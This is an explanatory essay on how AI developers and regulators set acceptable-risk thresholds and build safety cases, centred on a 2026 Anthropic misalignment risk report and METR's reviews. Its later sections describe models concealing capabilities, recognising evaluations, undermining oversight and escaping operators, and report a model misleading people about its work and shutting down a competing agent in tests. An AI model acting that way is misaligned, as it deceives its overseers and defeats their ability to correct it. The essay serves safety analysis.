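The older industries also have rules for cases where they can't calculate a probability. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Similarly, a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), lets inspectors concentrate mainly on the hazard when it is high or knowledge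 of the risk is uncertain.

Capability thresholds do something similar for AI, except that developers, not regulators, mostly decide when this is good enough.

### As low as reasonably practicable

If a risk falls between the two British nuclear figures, operators have to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Operators can usually stop only when the cost of a further safety measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

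ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a monitoring system would cost the developer of the flaw-finding model $3 million a year and prevent $2 million of expected harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the developer would probably have to install it, because $3 million is not grossly more than $2 million. If the system cost $200 million, the developer could refuse.

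Meeting the lower figure doesn't end the legal duty, either. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a planned British reactor, treats meeting the regulator's lower targets as only part of an ALARP argument.

ALARP would suit AI in one respect, because a developer can compare the cost and effect of one safeguard without knowing the model's total risk. Critics call the principle vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and hold back innovation. It also needs an upper limit on risk, because otherwise a developer could do everything practicable and still release a model that is too dangerous.

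### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably. They advise against releasing or withholding a model based on a risk estimate alone.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern what society cares about, which is harm to people outside the company. They also allow comparisons between dangers. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately may unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk in one field than in the other. It could notice this if it measured both in a common unit, such as expected deaths. A company that commits to a limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate above that limit, that the risk is acceptable.

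The calculation runs backward from the harm to the test. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A regulator decides that one model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that harms at least 500 patients. Analysts expect 40 attempts a year to take over a regional hospital network. They think that 1 in 100 successful takeovers would harm that many patients, since most wards can switch to paper. When the probabilities are small,

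added chance per year ≈ attempts × increase in success rate × chance that a success harms 500 patients

so the largest tolerable increase in the success rate is

0.001 / (40 × 0.01) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points

If 0.1% of attempts succeed without the model, no more than 0.35% may succeed with it. To turn this into a capability limit, the analysts ask experts how often attackers would succeed with models of different skill. They measure a model's skill by the longest simulated attack it can reliably complete, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need.

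| Longest simulated attack | Attackers' success rate with the model | Added chance of the disaster per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.12% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 8 hours | 0.2% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 20 hours | 0.6% | 1 in 500 |
| 40 hours | 2.1% | 1 in 125 |

The limit falls between 8 and 20 hours, so a cautious developer would require extra safeguards for any model that can do more than the 8-hour attack. According to the table, those safeguards must keep at least half of the attackers from getting help from a 20-hour model, and at least seven in eight from getting help from a 40-hour model.

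The result depends heavily on the weakest guesses. If 5 in 100 takeovers harmed 500 patients, instead of 1 in 100, the 8-hour model would exceed the limit and the threshold would drop to 2 hours. With 4 attempts a year instead of 40, even the 40-hour model would be acceptable without safeguards. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might also use expert judgement and general principles of safe design, such as several independent safeguards.

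Including probability can favour less caution. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold based only on the harm a capability *could* cause can be too strict when few attackers exist or defences are good.

A more serious objection is that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because so many inputs are uncertain, a developer could change the result a lot by slightly adjusting two or three of them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily manipulate the total. These measures would help, but whoever draws up the list of steps would still have a lot of influence over the result.

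### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk threshold needs a severity as well as a probability. Companies and legislators define severe harm very differently. The table describes California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Text and term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
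| OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | – |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | One incident, in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
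| RAISE Act, "critical harm" | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it |
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | A significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, that can spread at scale |

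New York has since amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law.

Whether a harm counts under SB 53 depends on how it happens as well as how large it is. An attack that seriously injured 500 hospital patients would be ten times over the law's injury threshold, but it might not count if a human attacker directed the break-in and used the model only to find flaws, because the model would have acted under human oversight. If an AI agent carried out the same attack by itself, the attack would probably count.

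The EU's definition has no minimum number of victims and includes violations of fundamental rights. It can therefore cover harms that the American definitions exclude, but only if the risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

These definitions mainly determine which dangers a developer has to address. None of them sets a risk threshold, because none states a probability. SB 53, for example, refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material, or only a higher one such as 1 in 100.

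### Tiers and margins in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating how much risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter uses three terms that need explaining.

**Systemic risk tiers** are levels that a developer defines for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and the developer may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For the flaw-finding model, the tiers could be the four lengths of simulated attack in the earlier table.

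**Acceptance criteria** are the developer's rules for using the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One rule might be that a model in the 20-hour tier is acceptable only if testers can't get past its safeguards in a month of trying. The developer has to justify these rules. If the risks aren't acceptable, it can't simply go ahead with development or release.

A **safety margin** allows for error in the tests, changes after release and safeguards that work less well than expected. If the limit is an 8-hour attack and tests tend to understate a model's skill by a quarter, the developer might treat any model that can complete a 6-hour attack as having reached the limit.

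*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, uses "tier" differently from the Code, to mean a category of expected harm. Ideally, these tiers would combine numerical probabilities and severities. Scenarios would replace numbers that are too uncertain, and capabilities would be a last resort. The Code puts capabilities first, so a model in its "tier 3" has reached a certain capability but does not necessarily pose the amount of risk that a tier in the memo would indicate.

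Caputo and colleagues want safety margins to be larger in fields where measurements are poorer and in higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage. That is sensible, but neither they nor the Code gives a formula for how large the margins should be. The Code also leaves the level of acceptable risk to the developer, although the EU's AI Office can question the developer's reasons.

### Whether developers state a tolerance

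SaferAI checked how far developers had gone in defining acceptable risk. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. One researcher scored each part, and two others reviewed all the scores.

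The table gives the overall score, the score for risk analysis and evaluation (one of four equally weighted parts), and the score within that part for setting a tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Under 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Under 10% |
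| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Under 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Under 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Under 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | Under 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Under 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Under 10% |

Most companies give some qualitative description of the harm they want to prevent. Meta scored highest on this, at 75%, because it lists specific catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk. But no company combines a severity with a probability. OpenAI, for example, doesn't state what probability of severe harm it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. Almost no company describes seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

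These scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice could be better or worse. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. A developer that openly accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe every year could score well for stating its tolerance clearly. Some of the low scores reflect a demanding standard, since SaferAI researchers helped write the framework from which the criteria come, and no AI company has had decades to develop these practices. (SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.)

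Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The finding about probabilities is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

SaferAI also based its scores for Anthropic on version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. A later revision of the paper notes that version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed.

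### Who should set the limit

Developers currently decide how much risk is acceptable, and they have some good arguments for this. They know their models best and can revise a policy within weeks when they learn something new. A regulator that imposed a numerical limit would need enough expertise to check every estimate, and might have to make its own. Stelling and colleagues criticise vague commitments but concede that allowing discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

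The argument against letting companies set the limit is that the people who would suffer most of the harm have no say. If the flaw-finding model helps someone shut down a hospital, the developer may lose some business, but patients are injured. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limit, and that companies should do it only until regulators do. Caputo and colleagues agree that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, and add that competition pressures companies to cut corners, especially with their most capable models.

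A regulator could limit the combined risk from all developers, which no single company can do. But the companies it oversees may gain influence over it, and it knows less about their models than they do. Governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, so neither side can estimate the risk well alone. AI regulators could copy how British nuclear regulation divides the work. The operator has to show that its plant is safe, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether the demonstration is good enough, and nobody may run the plant without a licence from that office.

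Experts can't calculate how much risk is acceptable, whoever employs them. Participants in the OECD workshop warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. Setting a limit of "one in a million", for example, means deciding how much one group of people may endanger another. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels of members of the public and other affected groups as one way to inform such decisions.

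### Whether benefits may offset risk

People accept more risk from useful things, and regulators take this into account. American nuclear regulators compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the main alternative. Maritime regulators used company revenues to calculate how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to shipping.

That method would work badly for AI. A model that helped cure a disease might earn its developer far less than one used mostly for entertainment. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly with great uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. Even a correct total can hide unfairness, if software companies get the benefits and hospital patients bear the risk. Regulators can partly correct for this. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near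 schools, hospitals and prisons.

Still, developers reasonably argue that withholding a model can lead to deaths. Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and Google promised in 2018 to proceed with a materially risky AI application only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call that threshold very vague because much depends on how Google measures the benefits and risks. Caputo and colleagues think that benefits should eventually count, but that assessors should focus on harm until they can measure benefits better.

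Benefits and harms are easiest to compare when they are of the same kind. If releasing the flaw-finding model to hospitals' technicians would prevent five attacks a year and enable two, the release makes patients safer, and no one has to put a price on an injury. Assessors could count such benefits now, using the same kind of evidence they would require for a harm. Faster economic growth and future medical discoveries are much harder to compare with injuries to patients.

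The stage at which benefits are considered also matters. Some British safety guidance excludes them from consideration once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues interpret this as a rule for applying the limit, and argue that whoever sets the limit should consider benefits. A government could therefore allow more risk from AI than from a less useful technology, but a developer whose model exceeded the limit could not argue that its benefits justified an exception.

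## Safety cases and risk reports

Before releasing a model, a developer may have test scores, results from an uplift trial, an estimate of the damage and a limit on acceptable damage. Someone then has to combine these into one judgement and explain it to people who did none of the work. Older industries often do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

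### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each, and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. It also has a scope, because a system that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. For the flaw-finding model, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, which ten vetted security firms can use for a year |
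| Main claim | The release adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that harms 500 patients |
| Supporting claim | Attackers can't get into the firms' accounts |
| Evidence | Outside testers tried for a month to get into the accounts and failed |
| Argument | The testers were at least as skilled as the likely attackers and had as much time, so attackers would probably fail too |

If the testers had been students with no hacking experience, their month of failures would support the claim much less, so a safety case needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers can easily leave this argument out because the evidence seems sufficient on its own.

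*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Development includes training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face before release, so a safety case that started at release would have come too late.

Developers have only started to work this way. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached. It began releasing Astra, a model it rates Critical, in the same month, so it evidently doesn't require a finished safety case even for a model with that rating.

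Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a risk rating such as "low". A rating becomes a claim about safety only when somebody compares it with a limit. Safety cases and risk reports are otherwise built in much the same way, and people at Anthropic have used both names. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) discusses a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and needed information from hundreds of people.

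### Cannot, would be stopped, would not

Most safety cases for AI use some mixture of three arguments. The developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model wouldn't try to cause it.

The first is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. Bowman reports that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things".

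The second argument depends on whether the safeguards are running as well as on how good they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong about all 133 million chats, even if the filters had passed every test.

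The third argument needs evidence about propensity, which evaluators find hard to get from a model that may recognise a test.

Bowman concludes that the traditional approach, built on these three pillars, is inadequate for today's models. If no single argument is strong enough, a developer has to combine several weaker ones, and how it combines them matters a great deal.

### How confidence falls along a chain

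Suppose a safety case rests on five claims that all have to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the assessor's confidence in all five together is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

An assessor who is 95% confident in each of five independent claims should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. With ten such claims, that confidence falls to about 60%. To be 95% confident that all five are true, the assessor needs about 99% confidence in each.

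The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, which is different from the chance of harm. If one claim is false, the model may still be safe for another reason, or nobody may attack it.

When claims depend on one another, multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong probability that all of them are true, and the result can be too high or too low. For five claims that are each 95% likely to be true, multiplying gives about 77%. The correct figure is 95% if the claims are all false in exactly the same circumstances, and 75% if no two can be false at once. An argument that needs every claim is therefore more likely to hold when the claims fail together than when they fail separately, as long as the 95% for each claim is right.

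Often it isn't right, because the assessor has taken something for granted in all five. Say the evidence for every claim comes from tests, and there is a 20% chance that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. If each claim is 95% likely when the tests are representative but only 50% likely when they aren't, confidence in the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.63

A shared weakness matters much more when each argument is supposed to hold even if the others fail. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model argues that the model can't take over a hospital network, that safeguards would stop it, and that it wouldn't try. Any one of these would be enough. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8% (0.2³).

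Now suppose that half of each argument's 20% chance of failure comes from the same source, a 10% chance that the model is hiding its capabilities and goals. If it is hiding them, all three arguments fail together. The chance that nothing protects the hospital therefore rises from 0.8% to about 10%. An assessor who looks at the arguments one at a time will miss this increase, because each argument still has a 20% chance of failing.

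### The eight claims in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) contains the most elaborate public argument of this kind. One section deals with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

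Anthropic classifies misalignment as known or unknown, depending on whether there is evidence of it, such as examples that researchers have seen. It also classifies misalignment as pervasive if it shows up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent if only certain inputs bring it out. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate and correct the model.

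The section then makes eight numbered claims.

| Claim | What Anthropic asserts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown misalignment that is severe but context-dependent is low |
| 5 | Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds |
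| 6 | Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the unknown pervasive kind |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose is low |

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody prevents that harm. The total risk is the sum over all the kinds. Multiplying the eight probabilities together would be a mistake because they don't form a simple chain.

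Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so for this known kind the argument relies on low harm (Claim 2) and mitigation (Claim 5). Claims 4 and 5 address context-dependent misalignment in a similar way. Anthropic is much less sure that it could prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, so there the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3. If Claim 3 is wrong, the only support left is Claim 6, which is stated only as "somewhat likely".

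Claims 7 and 8 cover what the sum leaves out. Anthropic considered eight pathways to harm, which broadly involve a model interfering with safety research, corrupting later models, escaping or hiding from its operators, or acting inside other AI developers and governments. Claim 7 is in effect that no important pathway is missing. This raises the old problem of the scenario called "other", and the evidence for the claim is mostly that people looked carefully. The 2025 pilot had nine representative pathways, so the list is still changing.

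### Four reasons for one claim

Anthropic gives four separate reasons for Claim 3. Each supports a weaker conclusion than the claim itself.

- Experience with earlier models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is also "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
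- The alignment assessment, which is Anthropic's set of tests for misaligned behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

Getting "very unlikely" out of two "unlikelys" and two "somewhat unlikelys" is legitimate if the four reasons are at least partly independent. An invented calculation shows how much depends on this. Start from even odds, and suppose that each "somewhat unlikely" reason would by itself bring the probability down to 30%, and each "unlikely" one to 20%. If the reasons are independent, their effects on the odds multiply:

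(0.3/0.7)² × (0.2/0.8)² ≈ 0.011

The probability is then about 1%. If all four are really the same piece of evidence described in four ways, it stays at 20%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are a different kind of evidence from the alignment assessment. But the first and last reasons both amount to people having looked for severe misalignment and not found it. This is strong evidence only if they would have found it if it existed, which Claim 1 is meant to establish.

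Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has severe misalignment, and that tests would reveal it 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model has strong covert capabilities that reduce the detection rate to 20%, the same clean results lower the chance only to about 8%. Claim 1 therefore determines how much the evidence for several of the other claims is worth, even though it doesn't appear in the sum.

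Anthropic acknowledges four limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers its methods for measuring evaluation awareness imperfect.

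The first and third limitations are the most serious because either could weaken Claims 1, 3 and 4 at once. A reader who treats the four limitations as small and independent will be too confident.

### What "very unlikely" means

All eight claims are in words, without percentages, and so are the overall ratings that Anthropic has given to this risk since 2025.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
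| February 2026 | Very low |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the third from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports the change from February to August and attributes it largely to behaviour in tests, where Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and, in one experiment, shut down a competing agent.

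The ratings show that the risk rose on at least two occasions, but not by how much. Between February and April, the risk rose but the main word in the rating stayed the same. The step from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or that it was fifty times as high.

Other fields have tried to fix this by attaching numbers to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale for its authors, and American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

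| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Somewhat unlikely | Not on the scale | Not on the scale |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the intelligence analysts' scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate scientists' scale. Neither scale includes "somewhat unlikely", which Anthropic uses twice in support of Claim 3. Neither defines a "low" risk, because the scales cover only probability and risk also depends on severity.

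Readers differ even more in how they interpret probability words when they have no scale in front of them. In 1964, Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, described a 1951 estimate that had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

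Printing a probability scale somewhere in the document does not ensure that readers interpret its terms as intended. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than the IPCC meant. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence gave the numbers next to the term.

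These differences have a large effect on Anthropic's argument. For the unknown pervasive kind of misalignment, if "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance, there is a 40% chance that nobody prevents the harm. A reader who gives "very unlikely" the highest value on the IPCC scale, 10%, gets 10% × 40%, or 4%. A reader who uses the top of the ICD 203 range, 20%, gets 8%. A reader who works in nuclear safety and takes "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand gets 0.04%. The highest answer is 200 times the lowest, although all three readers started from the same two claims.

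Neither scale would suit catastrophic risks well. The lowest term on the IPCC scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, and the lowest on the ICD 203 scale covers 1% to 5%. The British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is therefore too small for any ICD 203 term, and on the IPCC scale it gets the same term as 0.9%.

The argument for stating probabilities in words is that numbers can give a false impression of precision. That is a better reason to avoid "3.7%" than to avoid "between 1% and 10%", which shows the uncertainty and still lets a reader check the arithmetic. Under ICD 203, analysts should also distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that judgement. "Somewhat unlikely" can obscure this distinction, because it might mean that the evidence points to a probability of about 30%, or that weak evidence points to a very small one.

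### METR's review

On 20 October 2026, METR published an outside review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

An argument can be flawed and its conclusion still true. A reviewer might reject half of the eight claims as badly supported and still think the models of summer 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for instance because many things would have to go right for them to cause one.

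The agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be after a full investigation. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but could not independently verify that description. METR would therefore have missed any serious incident that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of its conclusions. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

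In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen additional non-public material for the review, and it did not endorse the claim.

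When a reviewer finds a developer's safety argument weak, what the developer should do next depends on whether the reviewer has other grounds for thinking the risk is low. If so, the developer mainly needs to write a better argument. Otherwise, nobody has yet shown that the risk is low, and the developer needs better evidence or more caution. A developer could read either review as approval, since neither finds that the risk is high.

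METR's reviews also separate the quality of the information from the quality of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. Assessing the two separately is useful because a coherent argument can rest on selectively chosen evidence, and honest evidence doesn't guarantee a good argument.

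### Arguing toward a conclusion

The oldest objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. A developer that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model wants to show that it is safe, so its staff will tend to look for evidence in favour and stop when they have enough.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work had missed serious dangers that had been in the design for decades, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

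Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. She said engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because they find more problems that way.

Anthropic's claims are open to this objection because all eight support the same conclusion, and a writer defending a rating of "low" would have produced a very similar list. However, Anthropic raised its rating in August, to its own disadvantage, and a company would have had little reason to do that if it had fixed its conclusion in advance.

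Engineers and reviewers have proposed several remedies, including Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. Changing the name is easy, but it probably doesn't change much else. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports.

A more demanding remedy is to list beside each claim the reasons it might be false, and to address each reason. For example, the claim that attackers can't get into the security firms' accounts might be false because an employee might sell them a password. The developer then has to produce evidence against this, lower its confidence in the claim, or admit that the question is open. Anthropic's list of four limitations partly does this, but readers can skip a list at the end more easily than an objection printed beside the relevant claim.

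A developer can also give a second team the same data and the same amount of time to argue that the model is dangerous. If the second team can't build a plausible case, that is better evidence of safety than more argument from the first team. Anthropic had Claude review the August argument. This may catch errors in the reasoning, but a favourable review from Claude is weak evidence that Claude models don't conceal misalignment.

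Publishing earlier versions of a review makes pressure on the reviewer easier to notice. After Anthropic planned changes to the February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

Finally, someone other than the report's author can choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should at least do so next time. A reviewer the trust chose would not owe the job to the people whose rating was under review, but would still depend on Anthropic for access.
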